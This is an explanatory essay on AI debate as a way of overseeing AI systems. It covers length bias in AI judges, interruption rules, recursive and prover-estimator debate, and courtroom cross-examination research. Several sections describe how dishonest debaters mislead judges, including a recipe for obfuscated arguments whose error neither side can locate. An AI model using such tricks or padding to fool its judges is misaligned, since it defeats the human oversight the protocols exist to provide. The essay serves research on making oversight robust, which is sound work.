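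A word limit also leaves thinking time unlimited, whereas speakers in a timed oral debate have to think and talk within the same few minutes. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their turns. Judges saw each pair of turns only after both debaters had finished, so that they couldn't use writing time as a clue.

### What length does to verdicts

Khan and colleagues chose their limit after noticing that their AI judge might be rewarding length. Debaters who revised their arguments in response to criticism won more often, but their arguments had also grown much longer. To separate the effects of revision and length, they held a tournament between debaters with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words. Debaters with higher targets won more, which suggests that a debater allowed to write more than its opponent has an advantage. But the tournament measured wins,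 so it doesn't show how accurate the judge would be if both sides wrote 100 words or both wrote 300.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, which made the transcripts longer while keeping the two sides equal. Accuracy stayed high with GPT-4-Turbo as judge but fell significantly after two rounds with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The extra text seems to have confused the weaker judge, although the cause could have been the additional exchanges rather than the length.

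AI judges were more accurate when debaters could present only quotations from the story than when they could add arguments, and least accurate when they saw arguments without the quotation system. Arguing in their own words apparently helped debaters who had the wrong answer. A rule could therefore limit arguments more tightly than quotations, the reverse of the rule in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Such a rule would work only in debates about a text or some other record that software can check.

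Human judges may also favour longer arguments, but the evidence is uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, lengthening one side's argument moved verdicts 11.1 percentage points toward that side (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3), so the effect could be zero. The longer version also contained an additional supporting reason. Some judges may have responded to that reason rather than the length, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

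*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, measured a preference for longer replies of 12.9% among human judges and 17.3% among AI judges. A longer reply may be better, so these figures are not error rates. *AudioJudge* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing pairs of spoken answers that had received equal ratings, and all the AI judges still preferred the longer one.

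Two studies seem to contradict each other about whether current AI judges favor longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI models. On a widely used collection of paired answers, they found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, and asked five of the same models to compare the two versions of each. An unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

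| Judge | Bias toward padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Both results can be right, because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and a judge with a clear reason to prefer one may pay little attention to length. Length has more influence when the content is the same. *AudioJudge* similarly reports that the bias mainly affects answers of nearly equal quality. This could be a problem for debate because two copies of the same model may argue about equally well, and the judge may be least able to tell them apart on the questions where she most needs help. Norman and colleagues also warn that they tested only one set of judging instructions.

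Padding may be less dangerous than these scores suggest if judges can still recognise when a longer answer is more complete. Soumik tested whether they can, using 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) collects human preferences between long answers. In a test sample, GPT-4o disagreed with people in 419 cases and chose the longer answer in 248 of them, or 59%. This is a fairly mild tendency to favor length, and the people may sometimes have been wrong. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in online debates and compared the results with a ranking computed by a formal method. With simple instructions, the models matched that ranking best on the shortest quarter of arguments and less well on longer ones, with a slight recovery for the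 longest. Giving the models examples or asking them to reason step by step reduced the difference.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on accuracy. It tested whether reward models, the programs that score answers during AI training, could pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. Four of the five models were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. The largest difference among these four was between 81.2% accuracy with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. The fifth model, DeBERTa, had the opposite bias, scoring 49.5% with concise correct solutions and 83.7% with verbose ones. After an adjustment meant to remove the influence of length, DeBERTa scored about 46% on both, so its apparent success with verbose solutions seems to have come almost entirely from their length.

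Judges can be biased toward longer or shorter arguments, so a good rule should keep the two sides' turns similar in length, with a minimum as well as a maximum. Khan and colleagues' range of 70 to 150 words does this only loosely, since one argument could still be twice as long as the other. Equal lengths are impossible when one side writes a full solution and the other a critique. Developers who train AI critics have also found that a strict word limit can stop judge hacking but keep a critic from explaining its objections. None of these experiments shows the best limit. Finding it would require running the same debates at several lengths, keeping the sides equal, and counting the judge's errors at each length.

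### Points of information and objections

An interruption lets an opponent challenge a claim before the speaker bases further arguments on it. British Parliamentary debate allows this through points of information, except during the first and last minutes of a speech. The speaker may refuse a point but has to answer any she accepts, and Flynn suggests taking two or three. Judges frown on barracking, or offering points so constantly that the speaker can't continue, and the chair should stop it. Lincoln's Inn uses five-minute speeches with the same protected first and last minutes. Its speakers should accept at least one point and may decline the rest.

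Points of information shift the burden of answering from the opponent to the speaker. A fifteen-second point has room for nearly 40 words, which is enough to assert an objection but not to prove it, and the speaker has to answer in her own speaking time. This should discourage speakers from making many weak claims. It also makes honest speakers vulnerable to objections that take little effort to make, which may be why the rules let them refuse points. But because the speaker chooses when to accept a point, she can wait until she has finished her weakest argument. Tournament results can't show whether any of this makes judges more accurate.

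A lawyer's objection works differently because the judge rules on it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer who wants to preserve a complaint for appeal must generally object promptly and state the specific ground, such as that a question asks the witness to repeat hearsay. The lawyer can't use the interruption to dispute the facts. If the judge sustains the objection before the witness answers, the jury never hears the answer. In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined the results of many mock-jury experiments and found that evidence still affected jurors' verdicts even when a judge had told them to disregard it. A prompt objection may therefore prevent an influence that a later instruction can't fully remove. The experiments mostly measured whether verdicts shifted, not whether they were right.

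### Interruptions at the Supreme Court

At the US Supreme Court, the judges do much of the interrupting. They question each lawyer throughout the argument and often cut off the lawyer or each other. In *Justice, Interrupted* (2017), the legal scholars Tonja Jacobi and Dylan Schweers counted interruptions in transcripts of the Court's arguments. Over twelve years, women made up 24% of the bench on average, but they received 32% of the interruptions and made only 4% of them. In the 2015 term, about two thirds of interruptions between justices targeted the three women. Conservative justices also interrupted liberal justices more than liberal justices interrupted them.

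In October 2019, the US Supreme Court announced that it would generally not question a lawyer during the first two minutes of an argument. Like the protected first minute in a debating speech, this lets lawyers state their position before anyone challenges it. A larger change came in May 2020, when the pandemic forced the Court to hear arguments by telephone. The justices asked questions one at a time in order of seniority, with a few minutes each, while the Chief Justice kept time. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had rarely spoken at arguments for more than a decade, began asking questions regularly. Even with turn-taking, the legal scholar Leah Litman found in *Muted Justice* (2020), the Chief Justice cut off female justices' questioning more often than male justices'.

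Since returning to the courtroom in October 2021, the justices have combined the two systems by questioning each lawyer freely and then taking turns in order of seniority. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that month that research on interruptions had influenced the change. Arguments now often run well past their scheduled time because every justice gets a turn.

These studies measured participation, but other research on the Court's questioning has looked at votes. In 2010, Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found that the side asked more questions was more likely to lose. Justices may simply ask harder questions of the side they already doubt, so the finding doesn't show that interruptions cause lawyers to lose. The Court mostly decides disputed questions of law, so researchers have no list of correct answers for checking whether any questioning rule improved its decisions.

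### Speaking time in groups and on television

Rules against interruption make people wait to speak, which can reduce the number of ideas they contribute. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe investigated why people produce fewer ideas when brainstorming together than the same number of people produce alone. In one experiment, they put people in separate rooms and used signal lights to make them speak one at a time. Even when the people taking turns couldn't hear each other, they produced at most about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked. Diehl and Stroebe called this effect production blocking. While people wait, they may forget an idea or decide that it's no longer worth mentioning. The experiments counted ideas, so they are relevant to whether a debate brings out every objection, but they are weak evidence about whether a judge would decide correctly.

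A group's decision rule can also affect who speaks. Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg had 94 groups of five people discuss how to redistribute income, and varied the number of women in each group and whether decisions required a majority or a unanimous vote. Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their equal share and faced more hostile interruptions. Requiring unanimity narrowed the gap in groups with few women. People who spoke more also had more influence. The experiment did not measure accuracy, because the question had no correct answer.

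In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy by giving groups a range of tasks, including puzzles with right answers. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation tended to do worse. This is a correlation, and the group members were trying to help each other, unlike debaters. In a debate, equal time helps prevent one side from drowning out the other, but it doesn't help the judge much if one side needs 20 words for a falsehood and the other needs 60 to correct it.

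Television producers have tried to enforce equal time by muting microphones. In the first US presidential debate of 2020, Donald Trump repeatedly interrupted Joe Biden and the moderator. For the final debate, the organisers muted each candidate while the other gave a two-minute opening answer on each topic, and in 2024 CNN and ABC muted whichever candidate wasn't meant to be speaking. The final debate of 2020 was calmer, but the moderator had changed and both candidates had seen the reaction to the first one, so muting may not have been the main reason. A calmer debate also doesn't necessarily leave viewers better informed. The nearest controlled evidence is an experiment by Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves, published in 2005, in which actors played candidates who made the same arguments either politely or while interrupting and rolling their eyes. People who watched the rude version trusted politicians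 less. The main outcome was trust, so we can't learn from the experiment whether interruptions lead voters to false conclusions.

### Interrupting an AI debater

Most AI debaters exchange complete texts, so they can't interrupt each other. Models also have less need to interrupt than people do. They can reread the transcript before replying, so waiting shouldn't make them forget an objection, and in a simultaneous debate both write at once. To allow interruptions, experimenters would have to release each turn in pieces and let another model stop it partway through.

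*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes a system in which a listening model can interrupt a speaking model. The speaker sends its message in chunks of 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, and the listener decides after each chunk whether to interrupt. In the debate experiment, one debater argued for the correct answer to an academic question and another for an incorrect one. A moderator asked questions and chose the winner. Only the moderator could interrupt, and it was supposed to do so once it was confident of the answer.

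Models without special training interrupted too early. In a separate task about scheduling meetings, they cut in after the first chunk of a message 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had nearly four chunks. They then had to ask for what they had missed, which made the conversations longer. In a guessing game, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding of the clues as good or complete even when its guess was wrong. The researchers therefore trained models to interrupt better by simulating how conversations would continue after an interruption at each possible point, and rewarding interruptions that shortened the conversation without making the result worse.

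| Debate format | Moderator's accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 58.3% | 1,598 |
| No interruption, debaters told to be concise | 59.0% | 838 |
| Trained moderator may interrupt | 62.0% | 794 |

The trained moderator halved the length of the debates, but telling the debaters to be concise shortened them almost as much. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the margins of error, which are about 3 to 7.5 points, and the experiment used only 100 questions. So interruption probably did no harm here, but there is no clear evidence yet that it works better than asking debaters to be brief. A judge who stops listening when she feels confident may also miss the argument that would have changed her mind, as may have happened to the judges who ended debates too early in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

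There seems to be no published test of how letting an AI debater interrupt its opponent affects a judge's accuracy. The closest result is from the scheduling task, where the researchers let all three agents interrupt each other. The agents said less in each round but needed about 20 rounds instead of 13, and they succeeded about as often as they did without interruptions. Unlike debaters, those agents shared a goal. A dishonest debater would have good reason to interrupt just before its opponent presented its best evidence.

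A safer version would let each debater finish and then let the opponent attach short notes to particular sentences before the judge reads the turn. In the warehouse debate, the wiring side could write "the bank required this policy" beside the claim about the insurance. The judge would see the objection next to the claim, as with a point of information, and the speaker could still make her full argument. The notes would need their own word limit, because otherwise a debater could bury a sound argument under dozens of weak objections.

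## Narrowing a debate to one disputed claim

When a turn contains more claims than the opponent can answer, the rules can let the opponent pick one and make the rest of the debate about it. The other side then defends that claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and the opponent picks again. After enough rounds, the claim still in dispute is one the judge can check herself. AI researchers call this recursive debate.

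### Ten rounds to a single number

Suppose the owner of the burnt warehouse claims $610,000 from his insurer for 1,024 items of stock, and the insurer says the true total is $600,000. The insurer is right, because the owner listed item 700, a crate of lamps, at $10,400 instead of $400. The judge has time to check only one item against its invoice.

In each round, the owner states a subtotal for each half of the items still in dispute, and the insurer challenges one half.

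| Round | Items in dispute | Owner's two subtotals | Half the insurer challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | $290,000 and $320,000 | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | $165,000 and $155,000 | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 513 to 768 | $75,000 and $90,000 | 641 to 768 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 699 and 700 | $650 and $10,400 | 700 |

The subtotals must add up to the figure the owner is defending, and the judge can check this with one addition. If that figure is false, at least one subtotal is also false, wherever the owner hides the extra $10,000. The insurer challenges a false subtotal each round, and after ten rounds the judge looks up one invoice. If the owner's total had been correct, he could have given correct subtotals in every round, and every challenge would have ended at a correct item.

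Each extra round doubles the length of the list a debate can cover, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million items and 30 for about a billion. The challenges are also very short, so the owner gains nothing by making his list too long to answer in full. But the insurer has to know which half is wrong in every round.

### What debate could settle in principle

Irving and colleagues used the same kind of halving in 2018 to show how much a debate could settle. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below an enormous limit, such as 2^100, where no computer could test the numbers one at a time. In a debate, one side states how many primes there are in each half of the range, the other side says which count is wrong, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After 100 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test quickly.

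Their general result concerns a class of problems called PSPACE. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A program can reuse its memory, so it may run for an extremely long time without needing much. Other problems in PSPACE include finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process over a huge number of steps, provided that the description of each moment stays short.

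Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with a manageable amount of computing time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Roughly, this works because the debaters can keep halving the part of a computation they dispute. A program with 1,000 bits of memory, including the record of its place in the program, can be in at most 2^1000 states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so a program that finishes takes at most 2^1000 steps. One debater states what the memory contains at the midpoint of the run, which takes only 1,000 bits, and the other says which half contains an error. They then repeat this on that half, and after 1,000 rounds they are disputing a single step, which the judge can check.

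The judge can settle fewer questions when a debate has fewer turns. Working alone, she can answer questions in the class P, which a program can solve in a manageable time. With one adviser who presents a solution, she can answer those in NP, whose solutions she can check in a manageable time. Allowing a reply lets her answer harder questions, because she can trust a solution that survives the best possible objection. Each additional turn extends the range of questions she can answer. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem, the limit is PSPACE.

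A debate of this kind follows one line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. In the holiday example, if the side defending Alaska responds to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was enough to counter Alaska.

Perfect play is a very strong assumption because it may require debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They argue that, in theory, a judge's limits need not restrict how capable the systems she supervises can become.

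### How little the judge needs to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate a judge has to inspect. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) the judge must read from the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

In their main method, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The judge reads the pointer, the result of the disputed step and its two inputs. For a calculation with m steps, the pointer takes log₂ m bits and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 steps.

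The same method can shorten the judge's work in any other debate. One debater writes out the reasoning the judge would have gone through, the other points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to show that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. They also proved that the problems a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class that allows the program solving the problem a fixed set of hints for each problem size.

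No method can reduce the judge's reading much further. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, could look in at most about a million different places, depending on what she reads. So if the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she needs to read at least 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 are enough for an input of that size, which seems slightly optimistic. If the judge's own reasoning would have taken as many steps as the cube of the input's size, their formula gives 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

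A bit is a poor unit of human effort because a person may need a lot of context to understand a single step. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when that power is limited.

### Free-form debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debates with people in place of AI systems. They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. Only the debaters understood the answers. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

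At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates didn't work reliably, even with intelligent, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. A dishonest debater could dodge a question by pretending not to understand it, then ask a new one to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The two sides often just repeated their most compelling points in slightly different words.

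Dishonest debaters also did well when they could set the framework. In the ice cube puzzle, a dishonest debater might say that the bubble takes up space below the waterline, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that the water must therefore fall to fill the space. The first two claims are true, but the water level stays the same because it depends on the cube's weight. The honest debater then has to rebut a misleading account instead of presenting a correct one, and the team thought honest debaters did worse in this position.

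The team was looking for ways its own rules could fail and wasn't measuring how often judges erred, so the results can't be compared with the accuracy figures from later experiments.

### Rules for choosing what to dispute

The team replaced free-form debate with a fixed procedure.

1. Both debaters state their answers at the same time, each with a few supporting subclaims.
2. After reading the other side's case, each debater may object to a subclaim or to the way the subclaims fit together.
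3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own case.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, which starts again from the first step.
5. When no challenged objections are left, or the debate reaches its maximum length, the judge decides who won the final round.

Because both sides start at once, neither can impose a framework on the other. The judge may use earlier rounds for context, but she judges only the last one. She assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater she catches lying loses, and she can accept any claim both sides agree on.

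The team illustrated the procedure with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater says eight. The dishonest debater says nine, including five up to 10, and the honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10. In the next round, the dishonest debater divides the five into three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, and the honest debater objects that there is only one between 5 and 10. The judge then only has to decide how many primes lie between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater used "between" ambiguously to count the number 5 in both groups, and such tricks led the team to let debaters question copies of each other.

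*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes more rules that the team added as debaters found new tricks. Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that together suggested something false, so the team added a question to each round about whether its claims supported the answer. Others could return to the same point indefinitely, so debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic.

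Claims about probability needed a different scoring method. Suppose a subclaim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, but the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 more than the honest one when the subclaim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less.

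### When nobody can find the mistake

These rules all depend on the honest debater finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In the dispute over the stock, suppose the insurer is confident from the owner's bank records that the total is too high, but neither side knows which item is wrong. The insurer has to guess which half to challenge in each round, with a one in two chance of being right. The chance of reaching the incorrect item, the lamps, after ten rounds is (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. If any guess is wrong, the judge checks a correct item and accepts the false total. It would take about 710 independent debates to have an even chance of finding the error, while the judge could get the same chance by looking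 up 512 invoices at random.

The insurer could tell the judge that the list must contain a mistake, but an insurer could say that about a correct list too. If the judge accepted this objection, she would also have to reject long honest arguments, but dismissing it would mean accepting obfuscated ones. Spot checks hardly help, because almost every item will be correct in either case. The bank records might settle this dispute, but an expert may doubt a conclusion because of an intuition built on years of experience, which is much harder to show a judge.

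Barnes ran into the problem while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from pipes. An argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, supported one answer. Barnes was fairly sure the answer was wrong, since it seemed to allow perpetual motion, but couldn't find the flaw in the argument.

Cryptography provides a cleaner example. Quick tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running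 the tests.

They also give a recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments. To argue falsely that the owner set the fire, a debater can pick something that nobody knows, such as whether the back door was locked, and claim both that the door was locked and that if it was locked, the owner set the fire. If we read "if" as logicians do, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if the door was unlocked and the second if it was locked. Splitting both claims the same way gives four claims, of which one is still false, and after ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024. The debater never needs to know which one is false. A persuasive version would use facts that seem more relevant than the door.

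Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They saw no obvious way to tell these from honest arguments, which could also be long and easy to overturn. They set out two honest arguments as trees, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about the final claims. Their evidence comes from a small number of examples by people who knew the rules well, so it doesn't show how often AI debaters would find this tactic. Even so, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 plan connected with the UK AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for debate to work.

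Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to search thoroughly or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. In complexity theory, this reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a judge can check in a manageable time with the help of random choices. Later protocols have tried to rely as much as possible on one of these two kinds of argument.

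### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) focuses on arguments short enough to search for errors. In its protocol, the proposer writes out every step at the start instead of revealing steps when challenged. The opponent reads them all and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The owner would have to produce all 1,024 invoices, and the insurer would search them for the one for the lamps.

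An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because the opponent can check every step. The honest debater needs only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

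The disadvantage is that somebody has to write out the whole argument, even if it has a billion steps. A recursive debate could reach a single step of such an argument in 30 rounds. The debaters must also predict accurately what a person would say about any step, because people judge only the step the opponent challenges.

Another version of the protocol allows for uncertain human judgments. Suppose an AI system is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study as flawed. It has to state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If the opponent challenges this figure, a group of people assess the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

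Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the protocol needs a limit on their effect. If the probability of each human judgment changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × ε for some fairly small number K. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², and the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For 10,000 steps, K has to be well below 100. For a fixed K, the number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. The published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million judgments of the challenged step when K is 1, though a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer.

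### Estimates instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursive structure but changes who has to find a mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to identify a false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. In the final round, the prover gains or loses by the difference between the estimator's last probability and a human judgment. Smaller rewards in earlier rounds depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other.

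A single-round version of the stock list illustrates the idea. The estimator believes that one item is wrong but doesn't know which, so it gives each item a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being correct. The owner picks an item at random and says that this estimate is too low. He is nearly always right, and gains 1/1,024 each time he is. But on average, once in 1,024 tries he picks the lamps, the item that is wrong, and loses 1,023/1,024. His average gain is therefore zero, so the obfuscated argument no longer gives him an advantage, even though the estimator never found the error.

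Now suppose the list is correct but the estimator reports one error. The owner gains 1/1,024 every time. An honest owner does better than a dishonest one, but by so little that it would take thousands of debates to tell them apart.

The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means a robust argument. In the simple cases below, ρ is the number of subclaims that support the conclusion divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn it.

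| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do | 17 | about 4 |
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| A total is correct only if all 1,024 items are | 1 | 1,024 |

In a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If the prover sometimes gives wrong answers, the estimator can limit the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover trained to maximise its reward should therefore learn to answer correctly.

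The prover may lose with a correct argument if that argument is unstable. The protocol allows this so that false arguments gain no advantage. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for a general audience, describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

The guarantee also requires the prover to know the answers to the subclaims it raises. The estimator may need much more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round. This term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the prover can raise only a few at a time. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a dishonest win on a particular one. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected it.

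Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the online summary, but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. This seems fair, because the original difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that depend on every step, and the new protocol deals with it by giving up on both kinds of argument.

### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

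*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The proposer breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so the opponent never has to know which subclaim is false.

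Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, so the drug has majority support. If that conclusion is false, at most 49 studies really support the drug, and the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the claim about each study rests on 99 further claims in the same way, and so on for five levels, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level. A single debate that checks one random claim at each level still has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4^5) chance of catching a false conclusion. About 4,700 debates would catch it with 99% probability.

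Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every individual question. But the protocol doesn't help with the stock list, where ρ equals the number of items. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking for verdicts. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes ways for a single AI system to prove its answer to a judge without an opponent, but they work only if a few wrong judgments wouldn't change the result or if the judgments follow a mathematical pattern, which human judgments probably don't.

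Debaters can sometimes make a delicate claim more robust by claiming less. The owner's total of $610,000 is correct only if every item is, but a claim that the stock was worth at least $500,000 would still hold despite a mistake about the lamps. Mathematical proofs can't be made more robust this way, since one false step can invalidate the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit proofs for a computer to check when a claim is mathematical, and use prover-estimator debate when it rests on a large amount of uncertain evidence.

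A long legal contract fits neither category, because a misplaced comma can cost millions and no program can check whether the wording matches what the parties intended. Doubly-efficient debate seems more suitable, because an opponent can read the whole contract and show the judge the one clause that is wrong.

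## Cross-examination of witnesses in court

Recursive debate tests a claim by making its author break it into parts. Trial lawyers do something similar when they cross-examine witnesses. Suppose a night guard testifies that she saw the owner of a warehouse at the back door just before it caught fire. The owner's lawyer doesn't know what she saw, but he can ask how far away she was standing, whether the light was on, and why she never mentioned the owner to the police that night.

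John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on the law of evidence first appeared in 1904, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Several US Supreme Court justices have quoted him. Cross-examination might make a witness's answers more accurate by leading her to correct a mistake or admit a lie. It might also help jurors decide whether to believe her, even if her answers don't improve. Psychologists have tested both possibilities and found little support for either.

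### Adults who change their answers

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft and took statements from them. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined each student. The experimenters had told the barrister that it would help the client if the witness changed her account on four particular points, and let the barrister choose which courtroom techniques to use. Nobody changed all four answers, but 73% of the students changed at least one. They changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%.

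The study was small, and it had no group of witnesses who answered neutral questions after the same delay, so forgetting may explain some of the decline. *The Effects of Cross-Examination on Children's Reports* (Coburn, 2020) describes a later experiment by Fiona Jack and Rachel Zajac that separated the effects of forgetting and pressure. Children, teenagers and adults watched a film of a non-violent crime and answered eight yes-or-no questions about it. About eight months later, an interviewer simply repeated four of the questions and cross-examined the participants about the other four. The participants changed more of their answers under cross-examination.

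Half of the participants had listened to a recording of their first interview just before the second. This made them less likely to change their answers to the repeated questions, but it made no difference under cross-examination. People changed answers they had just heard themselves give, which suggests they were yielding to the questioner and hadn't simply forgotten what they saw.

### Children and coached lies

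Most research on cross-examination concerns children, whose word is often the main evidence in trials for sexual abuse. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), in *Disorder in the courtroom?*, review a series of experiments that began by taking five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. An interviewer later asked the children four yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had tried on handcuffs. Eight months later, another interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong, using questions modelled on court transcripts. She might ask whether the handcuffs were heavy, then suggest that someone had told the child to say he had worn them.

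Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as an incorrect one, and their final answers were no more accurate than chance. Nine- and ten-year-olds did better. They were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still gave up 43% of their correct answers.

Repeated questioning alone can make children less accurate. Sarah O'Neill and Zajac therefore asked some children the original questions a second time and cross-examined others. Accuracy fell in both groups, but several times as much after cross-examination. In another experiment, an adult who had been on the trip asked the children the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. Most had evidently kept the memory and changed only their answers.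 Courts allow a similar remedy, re-direct examination, in which the side that called the witness questions her again. It may not repair everything, because when Coburn tested it with 222 children who had seen magic shows, it restored their accuracy about details that routinely varied from show to show, but not about unexpected departures from the routine.

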